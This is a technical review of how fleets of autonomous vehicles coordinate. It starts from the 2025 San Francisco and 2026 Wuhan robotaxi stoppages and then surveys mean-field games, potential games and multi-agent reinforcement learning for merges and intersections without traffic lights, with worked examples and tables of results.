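On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. These requests spiked, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

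City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, workers had to retrieve Waymo cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that the city's emergency managers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

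SFCTA's count of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably too high. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, but that only a little over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars must have stopped more than once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* adds that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

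The cars' driving software seems to have worked largely as designed. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller outages. But such checks can stop hundreds of cars if they all need confirmation at once.

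The cars were coupled because they shared a remote staff, much as merging cars share a gap. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose 40 of them were free to help and each answered one request a minute. If 50 requests arrived every minute, 200 cars would be waiting after 20 minutes, and the newest would wait five minutes for an answer. Demand only 25% above capacity is enough to block an intersection, and each blocked intersection delays the cars behind it.

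Losing contact with the cars altogether could be worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that if all wireless communication had failed, the cars couldn't have received remote help. The center calls for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed staff.

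#### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

A failure in China looks more like a fault in a shared system. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). The next day, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that a traffic officer had said at least 100 cars were affected. The exact cause was still under investigation. Nobody was reported injured, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

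Batteries can be a common weakness too. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the holiday.

These causes call for different precautions. Releasing an update to a few cars first can reveal a software defect before it reaches the whole fleet. A staged release would not have prevented the San Francisco stoppages, because the software was already in use and the power cut exposed hundreds of cars to the same rare condition on the same day. The cars needed a way to clear the road without waiting for an answer. Waymo is updating its whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

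## Mean-field approximations for large numbers of cars

Joint optimisation, plan exchange and leader-follower games all get harder as cars are added. A mean-field approximation avoids this by letting each car respond to the density of traffic, in cars per kilometre, instead of to every other car. In a stream of 1,000 AVs, each car would otherwise have to predict 999 others that are also predicting it. With density, it needs only one number for each stretch of road at each moment, and all 1,000 cars can use the same numbers.

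The approximation works because one car among many barely changes the density, so each car can treat the density as given when it plans. But all the cars together determine the density, so the density they plan for must match the one their plans produce. Transport planners have long used a similar idea for route choice. Wang and colleagues trace it to Wardrop, who in 1952 described an equilibrium in which no driver can shorten their travel time by changing their own behaviour.

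### A game between one car and the density

Huang, Di and colleagues (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Autonomous Vehicles Velocity Control*, applied the idea to speed. Their road carries only AVs and has no entrances or exits. Each AV chooses its speed from time 0 to time T to minimise its own cost:

cost = ∫ f(u, ρ) dt + V_T

Here u is the car's speed, ρ is the density where the car is, and f is the cost per second of driving at that speed in that density. V_T is a cost for where the car ends up, which Huang and colleagues set to a constant. One of their choices for f is

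f(u, ρ) = ½(u/u_max)² − u/u_max + (u/u_max)(ρ/ρ_jam)

where u_max is the speed on an empty road and ρ_jam is the density of standing traffic. The first term penalises kinetic energy, the second rewards speed, and the third penalises speed in dense traffic.

As the number of cars goes to infinity, with the average spacing fixed, the game reduces to two equations:

backward: ∂V/∂t + min over u of [f(u, ρ) + u × ∂V/∂x] = 0

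forward: ∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0

V(x, t) is the lowest cost that a car at position x and time t can achieve over the rest of the horizon. The slope ∂V/∂x is the amount by which that remaining cost rises for each metre further along the road. The backward equation, known as the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, balances the cost of driving at speed u now against the change in remaining cost that the movement brings. With the f above, the best speed is

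u = u_max × (1 − ρ/ρ_jam − u_max × ∂V/∂x)

limited to the range from 0 to u_max. The forward equation is the continuity equation. It expresses the fact that density rises on a stretch of road when more cars enter than leave.

The two equations are hard to solve together because they run in opposite directions in time. The backward equation starts from the known cost at time T and depends on the density at every earlier moment, while the forward equation starts from the known density at time 0 and depends on the speeds at every later moment. The simplest method is to guess the density, solve backward for the speeds, solve forward for a new density, and repeat. Huang and colleagues note that this converges only for short horizons. They instead divide the road and the horizon into cells and solve all the resulting equations at once with Newton's method, starting on a coarse grid and refining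 it.

The grid of 120 road cells and 480 time steps has about 173,000 unknowns, whether the road carries 100 cars or 10,000. Each autonomous vehicle then looks up the speed for its own position and time.

### Slowing before a dense patch

Suppose u_max is 30 m/s and an AV is in light traffic at 20% of jam density. A patch at 80% of jam density starts 600 metres ahead. It stays in place for 40 seconds and then clears, leaving the density at 20% everywhere. With the cost above, a car that sets its speed using only the density around it drives at 24 m/s in the light traffic and 6 m/s in the patch. The table compares this car with an AV that plans 60 seconds ahead.

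| | First 40 seconds | Last 20 seconds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted car | 24 m/s for 25 s, then 6 m/s for 15 s | 24 m/s | −8.3 − 6.4 = −14.7 |
| AV that looks ahead | 15 m/s | 24 m/s | −11.0 − 6.4 = −17.4 |

The AV slows to 15 m/s at once and reaches the patch just as it clears. This plan minimises its cost function even though the AV finishes 90 metres behind the short-sighted car, because the function gives little weight to distance covered in dense traffic and penalises the short-sighted car's higher speed on the approach. In the formula for the best speed, the patch appears as a slope of 0.01 per metre, which gives 30 × (1 − 0.2 − 30 × 0.01) = 15 m/s.

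The 40 seconds can't be assumed, because they depend on what the other cars do. At a jam density of 140 cars per kilometre, about 40 cars a minute enter the patch if they approach at 24 m/s, and about 40 leave it. If they slow to 15 m/s, only about 25 a minute enter, so the patch clears sooner. If it clears after 30 seconds, the AV's best speed is 20 m/s, but more cars enter the patch at that speed than at 15 m/s. A solution of the two equations is a density and a set of speeds that are consistent with each other.

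Huang and colleagues simulated a ring road on which the density rose to 95% of jam density in one place and fell to 5% elsewhere. With the cost function above, traffic became uniform in about the time a car needs for one lap at free speed. AVs slowed well upstream of the jam and sped up immediately after leaving it.

### Short-sighted drivers and the classic traffic models

As the planning horizon shrinks to zero, the slope of V disappears and the best speed depends only on the present density, here as U(ρ) = u_max × (1 − ρ/ρ_jam). The continuity equation with such a speed rule is the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards (LWR) model, the best-known description of traffic as a fluid. The game therefore reduces to the LWR model when drivers ignore the future. Huang and colleagues prove this limit assuming the game has a unique, smooth solution for short horizons. In their simulation of the LWR model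 on the same ring, the jam's sharp edge weakened but lasted for the whole run.

The LWR model describes how jams spread and dissolve, but it can't produce stop-and-go waves. *Reinforcement Learning for Freeway Lane-Change Regulation via Connected Vehicles* (2024) attributes this to the assumption that speed always matches density. The Aw-Rascle-Zhang (ARZ) model adds a second equation in which speed takes time to adjust:

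∂(v + p)/∂t + v × ∂(v + p)/∂x = (U(ρ) − v)/τ

Here v is the traffic's speed, τ is the adjustment time, and p is a function of density that represents how drivers react to the traffic ahead. Small waves grow if, as density increases, the desired speed U falls faster than p rises.

Like LWR, the mean-field game has the weakness that speed can change instantly, because its AVs choose their speed directly. In the example, the AV jumps from 15 to 24 m/s. Huang and colleagues leave control of acceleration to future work.

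### What "nearly an equilibrium" means

Real roads have a finite number of cars, so speeds computed for an infinite number may not be exactly a Nash equilibrium. They form an ε-Nash equilibrium if no car can lower its cost by more than ε by changing its speed plan while the others keep theirs. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave 21, 41, 61, 81 and 101 cars the mean-field speeds, then computed each car's best alternative with the other cars' plans fixed. The possible cost reduction, relative to the cars' costs, shrank as the number of cars grew.

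The only proof that ε can be made as small as desired with enough cars is for separable costs, which are the sum of one term that depends on speed and one that depends on density. Huang and colleagues' second cost function is separable because its last term is ρ/ρ_jam. The theorem doesn't establish whether 100 cars are enough. For the cost in the worked example, the evidence is numerical. It is still unknown whether the general equations have a solution and, if so, whether it is the only one.

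The result also depends on several assumptions:

- the cars are indistinguishable and have the same cost function
- each car's cost depends on density only where the car is
- every AV knows the density along the whole road
- the cars' motion has no randomness.

The test also assumes that cars respond to a smoothed density, even in the finite game. Each car is treated as spread over a window a tenth as long as the road, which holds two cars on average when there are 21 on the road and ten when there are 101. The test therefore shows that the infinite game approximates a finite game between cars that respond to density, but not that responding to density is a good substitute for responding to the car in front.

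### Human drivers as a second flow

Models of mixed traffic can treat human drivers and AVs as two flows on the same road. Zhao and Yu describe the usual arrangement, in which each flow has its own continuity equation and a desired speed that depends on the total density. In *Scalable traffic stability analysis in mixed-autonomy using continuum models*, Huang, Di and colleagues modelled the AVs with a mean-field game and the human drivers with the ARZ model, using settings that make human traffic unstable on its own. The AVs helped stabilise the traffic, and how much they helped depended on their penetration rate and controller design.

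A rough calculation shows how much the share of AVs needed to damp ripples depends on their design. It mixes the human drivers from the earlier gain formula, who amplify slow ripples at 10 m/s, with AVs that keep the same 1.6-second time gap. If the AVs respond mainly to the leader's speed (α₁ = 0.05, α₂ = 0.9, α₃ = 0.82), the average gain falls below 1 at every frequency once they make up about 50% of the cars. If they respond more to the gap (α₁ = 0.25, α₂ = 0.9, α₃ = 0.5), they must make up about 88%. Wu and colleagues' figure of 6% was possible only because their AV let its gap vary freely.

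The number of cars also affects stability, even at the same density and penetration rate. Hayat, Piccoli and Xiang (2023), in *Stability of multi-population traffic flows*, found that mixed traffic below the critical penetration rate can be stable with few cars but become unstable as the number of cars and the road length increase together. They warn that small experiments can therefore give misleading stability conditions. The same effect appears with human drivers alone. By the gain formula, a ring with 12 of the drivers above is stable at 10 m/s, but a ring with 13 or more at the same spacing is not, because the slow ripples that grow fit only on a longer ring.

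Modeling AVs and human-driven cars as two flows also assumes that vehicles within each class behave alike. Zhao and Yu replaced the two classes with a continuous attribute that travels with the cars and reflects, for example, their desired speeds. Their model reproduced recorded traffic with 20% less error than the ARZ model.

### Selfish cars, a shared objective and averaged neighbours

Researchers use "mean field" for three different methods.

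In a mean-field game, each car minimises its own cost, which includes the effect of the density it meets but not the effect of the density it adds for others. In mean-field control, a designer minimises the cars' total cost by choosing one rule for all of them. The backward equation for mean-field control has an extra term, ρ × ∂f/∂ρ, which is the cost that one more car imposes on those around it. For both of Huang and colleagues' cost functions, adding it doubles the density term.

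Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, limit how much higher the total cost can be when AVs act selfishly instead of cooperating. They consider a finite number of AVs whose costs are never negative and whose effects on each other are symmetric. The AVs reach an equilibrium by minimising a function Φ, the sum of every car's own driving cost and the interaction cost between each pair, counted once. The total cost includes each interaction twice, once for each car, so it lies between Φ and 2Φ. The total cost of the plan that minimises Φ is therefore at most twice that of the best cooperative plan. This is a worst case, and the guarantee weakens when some cars affect others much more than they are affected in return.

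In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, AVs that each choose a route to minimise the total cost reach the same equilibrium as AVs under a central planner when the costs are convex.

Mean-field reinforcement learning averages over a car's neighbours rather than all the cars on the road. It estimates the value of an action from the car's own situation and the average action of the cars nearby. The average is a single number however many neighbours there are, but it can hide important differences between them. If one neighbour brakes at 5 m/s² and nine hold their speed, the average is the same as if all ten braked at 0.5 m/s².

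*α-Potential Games for Decentralized Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Di, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that, even with averaging, mean-field games can be computationally intractable.

### Where averaging fails

#### Few AVs

At 25 cars per kilometre and a penetration rate of 5%, a lane has one AV every 800 metres on average. A 500-metre stretch usually contains one AV or none, which is too few for a density to describe well, but it has enough human drivers to average over. *Mean-field limit of a hybrid system for multi-lane multi-class traffic* (2020) keeps every AV as an individual car and replaces only the human drivers with a density in each lane. Human lane changes then become a flow between the lanes' densities.

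The method also works for choosing the AVs' actions. According to *A rigorous multi-population multi-lane hybrid traffic model and its mean-field limit* (2022), the best controls in the car-by-car model converge to the best controls in the averaged model as the number of human drivers grows. One reason not to average the AVs as well, according to Piccoli, is that the limit requires controls that vary smoothly, but optimal controls often jump. Without that averaging, the problem still grows with the number of AVs, which is acceptable when there are few of them.

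#### Order in a single lane

Alanqary and colleagues note that on a single lane, a car's motion depends only on its own control and those of the cars ahead. Moving a slow truck from the front of a line to the back lets every other vehicle go faster but leaves the density unchanged.

Huang and colleagues' model preserves part of this order. An AV's speed depends on the traffic density predicted ahead of it, so cars behind it don't affect its plan. Cars also can't overtake each other, because cars at the same place and time have the same speed. But the model treats cars as points without length, so preventing their paths from crossing doesn't rule out collisions. It also assumes that all cars are indistinguishable, so it can't represent the truck.

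#### Merges

A density model can predict how many cars merge in an hour, but not whether a particular car can merge now, because that depends on individual gaps. At 20 cars per kilometre, the average gap is 45 metres, which is the length an AV needs to change lanes at 20 m/s with a 1-second spacing in front and behind. If the gaps alternate between 20 and 70 metres, the density is the same, but the AV fits into only half of them.

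Researchers have extended mean-field games beyond a single closed road. *Dynamic driving and routing games for autonomous vehicles on networks* (2020) applies them to road networks. *Enhanced Mean Field Game for Interactive Decision-Making with Varied Stylish Multi-Vehicles* (2025) uses a mean-field game for a single AV driving among human-driven vehicles. It represents the human-driven vehicles' combined influence with a mean-field term but gives each vehicle its own driving style. The paper criticises earlier mean-field driving methods for covering too few traffic scenarios and lacking comparisons with other game-based methods.

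#### Two particular cars

Collision avoidance is the hardest case, because the mean-field limit makes the effect of any one car negligible. Di and colleagues show this with ten AVs that start at the same point and drive to the same target, 2 units away. With weak interaction, as in a mean-field game, each AV gives every other AV a weight of one tenth, and the penalty for closeness depends so little on distance that moving 0.1 units apart reduces it by only 1%. As a result, the AVs followed nearly identical paths. With strong local interaction, each neighbour has full weight and moving 0.1 units apart halves the penalty. The AVs then spread out, although some briefly drove backwards when they could choose their speed freely.

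Di and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, use an α-potential function to compute plans for cars that interact strongly. When one car changes its plan, this function changes by the same amount as that car's cost, to within an error α. Minimising the function gives a set of plans in which no car can lower its cost by more than α by changing only its own plan. The method allows for differences between cars. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, large vehicles affected small ones more than the reverse, and one vehicle could still have cut its cost by 65% by changing its plan. After they rescaled the vehicles' costs to offset this imbalance, no vehicle could cut its cost by more than 4%.

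This precision brings back some of the growth in interactions that averaging removed. If every car interacts with every other, 30 cars form 435 pairs and 1,000 cars form 499,500, but if each car interacts with only a few neighbours, the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of cars. Hu and colleagues' largest test had 30 AVs. They also simulated three AVs changing lanes and eight crossing an intersection, where cars on the minor road learned to wait after the researchers reduced their penalty for slowing down. None of the tests included human drivers or a merge.

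Single-lane traffic is still difficult for the method. If each car responds only to the one ahead, the interaction is completely one-sided, and rescaling can at most halve the error bound.

The closeness penalty also can't guarantee a safe distance, because it is a term in the objective rather than a constraint. The algorithm keeps the AVs apart by computing their plans together, but each AV's policy depends only on the time and the AV's own position and speed. If one AV braked unexpectedly, the AV behind would therefore continue with its plan unless a separate safety filter stopped it.

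## Learned policies shared by many cars

The α-potential methods compute plans for one group of cars and must recompute them when the group changes. A shared learned policy can serve any group, but its network first has to learn while the other cars are also learning.

### Training one network with many cars

Several recent studies use multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which can train one policy for all the AVs in a loop:

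1. Every AV in the simulation receives a copy of the same policy network.
2. Each AV feeds its own observation into its copy and draws an action from the probabilities that come out.
3. The simulator moves all the cars and records each AV's observation, action, reward and next observation.
4. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the training program pools the records of all the AVs.
5. The critic estimates the expected return before and after each action, which shows whether the action turned out better than expected.
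6. The program makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, copies the updated network to every AV and starts again.

The comparison in step 5 is

advantage = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward and V is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic estimates a return of −40 as an AV approaches a jam. The AV brakes early and receives a reward of −1, and the next estimate is −38. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is −1 − 37.6 + 40 = 1.4, so early braking becomes more likely in that situation. (In practice, MAPPO combines these differences over several steps.) It also limits how far one update can go. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, a study of AVs at an intersection without traffic lights, set the limit at 20%. If an action had a probability of 0.30, an update gained nothing by raising it above 0.36.

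Pooling data from many cars helps because 20 AVs driving for 1,000 steps produce 20,000 records. These records are not independent, since AVs in the same jam encounter similar conditions. Cars also enter and leave during a run, so Fan and colleagues label every record with the car's identity to keep the program from joining one car's history to another's.

Studies differ in how much more information the critic receives than the AVs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, give the critic the position and speed of every vehicle, while each AV observes only itself, its six closest neighbours, some lane averages and the layout of the road. In *SIGN-MAPPO*, the critic receives only the AV's own observations, and "centralised training" refers only to the pooling.

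### Why independent learners face a moving target

A joint learner is a single network that chooses every AV's action, so it must choose among the huge number of joint actions counted earlier. Independent learners avoid this because each one updates its own network and treats the other AVs as part of the traffic, but that traffic behaves differently whenever another AV updates its network.

In the merge game, if the other car goes with probability q, going has an average cost of 10q and yielding has an average cost of 4 − 2q, so going has the lower cost when q is below 1/3. Suppose two independent AVs both start by going 20% of the time. Going then has an average cost of 2 and yielding 3.6, so both start to go more often. If an update takes them both to 60%, the average cost of going rises to 6 and that of yielding falls to 2.8, so both start to go less often. Each AV has learned the right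 response to the other's old policy, which has since changed. Rahmani and colleagues warn that this can make training oscillate instead of settling.

Sharing one network keeps the AVs from learning incompatible behavior, but two AVs with the same observation then choose each action with the same probability. In the merge, under the best such policy, each car goes a quarter of the time and the total cost is 6.5. A shared policy therefore needs inputs that distinguish the cars' roles. If the observation also includes which road the car is on, the same network can learn to yield when the car is on the ramp, and the total cost falls to 2.

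A central critic helps because the result of a given set of actions doesn't depend on how the cars chose them. When both cars go, the penalty is always 10. A critic that receives both actions can learn this once, whereas a critic that receives only one car's action has to revise its estimated penalty for going as the other car's policy changes, here from 2 to 6. Later rewards still depend on changing policies, so the central critic's target still changes, but less. MAPPO's critic usually receives the full state but not the actions, so it gets only part of this benefit.

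Graph networks let a policy or critic accept any number of cars. Each car is a node, and links connect the cars that affect each other. For each car, the network takes a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, computing each neighbour's weight from the states of that neighbour and the car itself. The weighted sum can preserve information that a plain average hides. In the earlier example of one neighbour braking at 5 m/s² while nine hold their speed, a network that puts 90% of the weight on the braking car obtains 4.5 m/s², whereas a plain average gives 0.5 m/s².

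Messages between AVs reduce uncertainty while driving. Liu, Cai and colleagues use one attention network for neighbouring AVs, which report their previous decisions, and another for human drivers, who reveal only their motion. In *SIGN-MAPPO*, the AVs announce before acting whether they intend to stop or go.

### When distant cars stop mattering

A critic that sees every car becomes impractical on a long road. Fortunately, an AV's effect on distant cars arrives late, and a discounted return gives late effects little weight. Suppose each human driver multiplies a speed change by H and passes it on d seconds later, the AV decides every Δt seconds, and rewards change in proportion to speed. The effect on the car k places behind then has the weight

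(H × γ^(d/Δt))^k

in the AV's return. With H = 1.05 and d = 1.6 seconds, as in the earlier examples, ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the expression in brackets is 0.89. The tenth follower has a weight of 0.33 and the twentieth a weight of 0.11. The first 27 followers account for 95% of the total and occupy about 620 metres of road at 10 m/s, so a critic that ignores everyone further back loses little.

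The ripple fades only in the return; on the road, it grows to 2.65 times its original size by the twentieth follower. A designer who wants to give the ripple more weight might raise γ to 0.999. The expression in brackets then becomes 1.03, so the weights grow with distance and no cut-off is safe.

The error from ignoring a distant car's action also has a limit that doesn't depend on a traffic model. If a change can reach only the adjacent car in one step, an action can't affect a car k places away for k steps. Ignoring the action then misjudges that car's return by at most γ^k times the largest possible return, where γ is the discount factor, assuming that rewards run from zero to some maximum. With γ = 0.99, this limit is still 82% of the largest possible return at 20 cars and falls to 5% only at about 300. It is therefore too loose to justify the short sensing ranges that researchers use,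 and the case for those ranges depends on how traffic behaves.

Fading can fail completely in a city when a queue reaches back to the previous intersection and blocks cars that were never heading for the one where the queue started.

### Early experiments

Flow, a software framework for training AVs in simulated mixed traffic, gave researchers common test problems, including the merge benchmark that Cui and colleagues used for comparison. Rahmani and colleagues credit Flow with showing that even a small share of AVs with learned policies can improve traffic flow.

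Maske, Chu and Kalabic (2019), in *Large-scale traffic control using autonomous vehicles and decentralized deep reinforcement learning*, simulated a two-lane oval 793 metres long and assigned a learned controller to each quarter of the road rather than to each car. Each controller received a coarse image of the traffic in its region and a little beyond, then set the lane and following distance of each AV in the region. Because the images extended past the borders, the controllers exchanged no messages. When a human driver stopped in the right-hand lane for most of a minute, a single controller reduced the congestion and four reduced it more.

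Maske and colleagues call the scheme "infinitely scalable", but they tested it with 4 AVs and 12 human-driven cars, or about 10 cars per kilometre of lane. Each controller could detect cars up to about 20 metres past its border, a distance that a car at the top speed of 30 m/s covers in two-thirds of a second. Neighbouring controllers may need more warning than that in dense traffic.

Vinitsky and colleagues went further towards decentralisation at a simulated bottleneck, where each AV chose its own actions.

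### Intersections without traffic lights

At an intersection, a learned policy can simply choose whether each AV stops or goes. An AV that stops at the entrance also holds back every human driver behind it, so a few AVs can control traffic as a traffic light would.

In *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one policy for four intersections in Colorado Springs, using the city's traffic counts. Each AV within 30 metres of the intersection observes the queue length and waiting time for eight directions of travel, and which parts of the crossing are occupied. It receives a reward equal to the average waiting time in its own direction if it goes, a penalty of the same size if it stops, and a penalty of 1 if it conflicts with another vehicle. If AVs from conflicting directions both choose to go, a fixed rule lets the one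 with the longer wait and queue go first. The table gives the change in average waiting time compared with the city's traffic lights.

| Intersection | 50% AVs | 60% AVs | 70% AVs | 100% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | +15% | 0% | −26% | −42% |
| II | −42% | −49% | −49% | −53% |
| III | +41% | +3% | −3% | −22% |
| IV | +16% | −8% | −10% | −67% |

With half the cars automated, the policy was worse than traffic lights at three of the four intersections. It beat the lights at all four only when at least 70% of cars were automated. Wang, Li and colleagues also claim that automating 5% of cars prevents congestion at an intersection with no lights, but they count traffic as congested only when its average speed is below 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

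The policy looks more useful as a backup for traffic lights. When the simulated lights failed, all-human traffic reached gridlock within 15 minutes, while traffic with 50% AVs kept moving. In the San Francisco power cut, robotaxis were a much smaller share of traffic, and some added to the congestion.

#### Fourteen intersections at once

In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied a similar policy to a network of 14 intersections in the same city. AVs controlled between 2 and 10 of them, and traffic lights controlled the rest. The researchers trained a policy for each AV share and ran each finished policy 100 times. With lights at all 14 intersections, the average wait was 6.17 seconds. The table shows the average wait in seconds when AVs controlled some of the intersections.

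| AV share | 2 intersections | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.89 | 6.90 | 6.43 | 5.74 | 5.94 |
| 50% | 5.86 | 6.63 | 7.92 | 6.11 | 7.02 |
| 80% | 5.76 | 5.91 | 6.31 | 5.09 | 5.95 |

The best result, with 80% AVs and 8 intersections, cut waiting by 17.5% (the paper rounds this up to 20%) and raised completed trips by 9%. Six of the 15 combinations in the table were worse than traffic lights alone. Using more AVs or giving them more intersections didn't reliably help. Liu, Fan and colleagues suspect that the poor results with six intersections come from the shape of the network, the routes and an unlucky choice of intersections. A city would therefore need to test each combination before switching off any lights.

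The measure of waiting also omits time that cars spend standing outside the control zone, which extends 30 metres from the intersection and has room for about four standing cars per lane. In the best combination, the three busiest intersections each handled 11 to 15% fewer vehicles than with traffic lights. The rise in completed trips is better evidence that traffic as a whole improved, because uncounted waiting can't inflate it.

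#### Crossing with imperfect messages

*SIGN-MAPPO* deals with messages that arrive late or not at all. Fan and colleagues simulated a four-way intersection with 90 vehicles, half of them AVs. Human drivers were hesitant, normal or aggressive in equal numbers. The first AV in each lane decides ten times a second:

1. It builds a graph from its latest information about the vehicles nearest the intersection, up to three per lane. A roadside unit supplies the motion of the human-driven cars.
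2. A small network estimates from each human driver's recent motion whether they are aggressive and whether they will enter the intersection within a second.
3. The shared policy proposes to stop or go.
4. The AV exchanges this proposal with the other AVs at the front of their lanes.
5. A fixed rule ranks the requests to go and changes an AV's request to "stop" if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one or with a human driver.

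The table shows results from 45 test runs.

| Controller | Vehicles that crossed | Vehicles in collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVs always go | 70.0% | 6.56% | 30.4 s |
| MAPPO with general attention | 73.0% | 6.68% | 30.0 s |
| MAPPO with a simple network | 74.6% | 3.89% | 31.1 s |
| First come, first served | 92.3% | 1.17% | 58.2 s |
| Wang, Li and colleagues' method | 92.6% | 0% | 52.9 s |
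| Time-to-collision rule | 100% | 0.20% | 97.5 s |
| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.5% | 0.10% | 35.3 s |

The crossing times in the first three rows are misleadingly short because they exclude the quarter or more of vehicles that never got across. Among the other methods, SIGN-MAPPO was by far the fastest and nearly the safest.

It is less clear how much of this comes from learning. One of the plain learned policies did barely better than always going, while SIGN-MAPPO also has the fixed rule in step 5. Late in training, that rule was still changing 20 to 25% of the policy's proposals. The comparison doesn't include AVs that always ask to go and leave the rest to the rule, so it can't separate the effect of learning from that of the rule. The exchange of proposals clearly mattered, since without it collisions rose from 0.10% to 1.22% and completed crossings fell to 90.8%.

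Delays of up to 180 milliseconds and losses of up to 50% of messages made crossings slower but barely changed the collision rate. These faults are fairly mild for cars that decide every tenth of a second. A car at 50 km/h moves 2.5 metres in 180 milliseconds. If losses are independent, five messages in a row go missing only 3% of the time, so a long radio outage would be a harder test.

Sudden human behaviour caused far more trouble. Fan and colleagues combined heavy traffic and mostly aggressive drivers with abrupt braking, acceleration and lane changes. Every vehicle still left the intersection, but 8.42% of them were in a collision. An estimate based on a driver's last few seconds of driving can't account for a manoeuvre that starts afterwards.

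### Merges and lane closures

Liu, Cai and colleagues trained AVs on a 1.3-kilometre road where some sections lose a quarter or half of their lanes. Each AV can speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on as before. A few safety rules adjust risky choices.

The team's reward weights each AV's own reward rᵢ in proportion to exp(−rᵢ/τ), which directs training towards the AVs that are doing worst. If three AVs have rewards of −1, −0.2 and −0.2, the worst-off AV has 43% of the weight with τ = 2 and practically all of it with τ = 0.05. The researchers lowered τ from 2 to 0.05 over the first half of training, so the network learned ordinary driving before concentrating on the hardest spots. Training with τ at 0.05 from the start was unstable.

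The study compared two learned versions, one with an ordinary central critic and one whose critic used a graph of all the vehicles. The rule-based AVs in the table used cooperative cruise control and cooperative lane changes. Speeds are averages in metres per second.

| Test | Humans only | Rule-based AVs | Ordinary critic | Graph critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cars, 40% AVs, quarter of lanes lost | 16.1 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 19.0 |
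| 40 cars, 20% AVs, quarter of lanes lost | 15.0 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 17.2 |
| 40 cars, 20% AVs, half of lanes lost | 8.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.7 |

The graph critic was slower in the easy case and faster in dense traffic, where each AV's choices affect more cars. In the hardest test, dangerous events such as near misses and emergency braking fell from 19% to 8.75%, but with 30 cars and 30% AVs on the same road, they stayed at 20%.

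When only a quarter of the lanes closed, the version with the graph critic had no dangerous events. But in several of these tests, the same number of cars slowed to a crawl in every run, for example one car in 25. The runs may have been nearly identical, and if so, repeating them adds little evidence of safety.

#### Learning from recordings

In their on-ramp study, Liu, Xie and Xiong train a policy using only recorded driving. They first train seven networks to predict how traffic will change, using the conservation of vehicles to check the density and speed the networks infer. They then train the policy on simulated drives of up to five steps, generated from these predictions. Because the policy could learn to exploit prediction errors, the training program subtracts half of the networks' disagreement from each predicted reward and ends the simulated drive if the disagreement is too large.

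With 15% AVs, average travel time fell from 145.8 to 117.0 seconds. A policy that learned by trial and error in the simulator reached 107.9 seconds, so learning from recordings achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. The imagined drives contributed little, since a method that used the same description of traffic without them reached 120.7 seconds. The description mattered more. When the training program instead concatenated the AVs' observations, travel time was 132.1 seconds with imagined drives and 135.9 without.

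The gains levelled off at around 30 to 35% AVs. The recordings came from the same simulator later used to test the policy, with AVs that explored to varying degrees. Recordings of real traffic would contain different drivers and fewer unusual actions.

### How far the tests reach

A policy that works only under its training conditions may have memorised them. The table lists what each study changed between training and testing.

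| Study | Human drivers | Roads | AV share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Same model | Five new intersections | Sudden drops, such as 90% to 50% |
| Liu, Fan and colleagues | Same model | Same network | Separate training for each share |
| Liu, Cai and colleagues | Same model, new mix of styles | One new layout | 20% and 30% after training at 40% |
| Liu, Xie and Xiong | Same simulator | Same merge | Several shares |
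| Fan and colleagues | New mix, plus abrupt manoeuvres | Fewer and more lanes | 25% and 75% after training at 50% |

Results in new conditions are encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their policy on four intersections, all with four arms. It also worked at a three-way intersection, where it outperformed the traffic lights when at least 40% of vehicles were AVs. *SIGN-MAPPO* kept the collision rate below 0.4% when lanes, traffic volume, AV share or driver mix changed one at a time.

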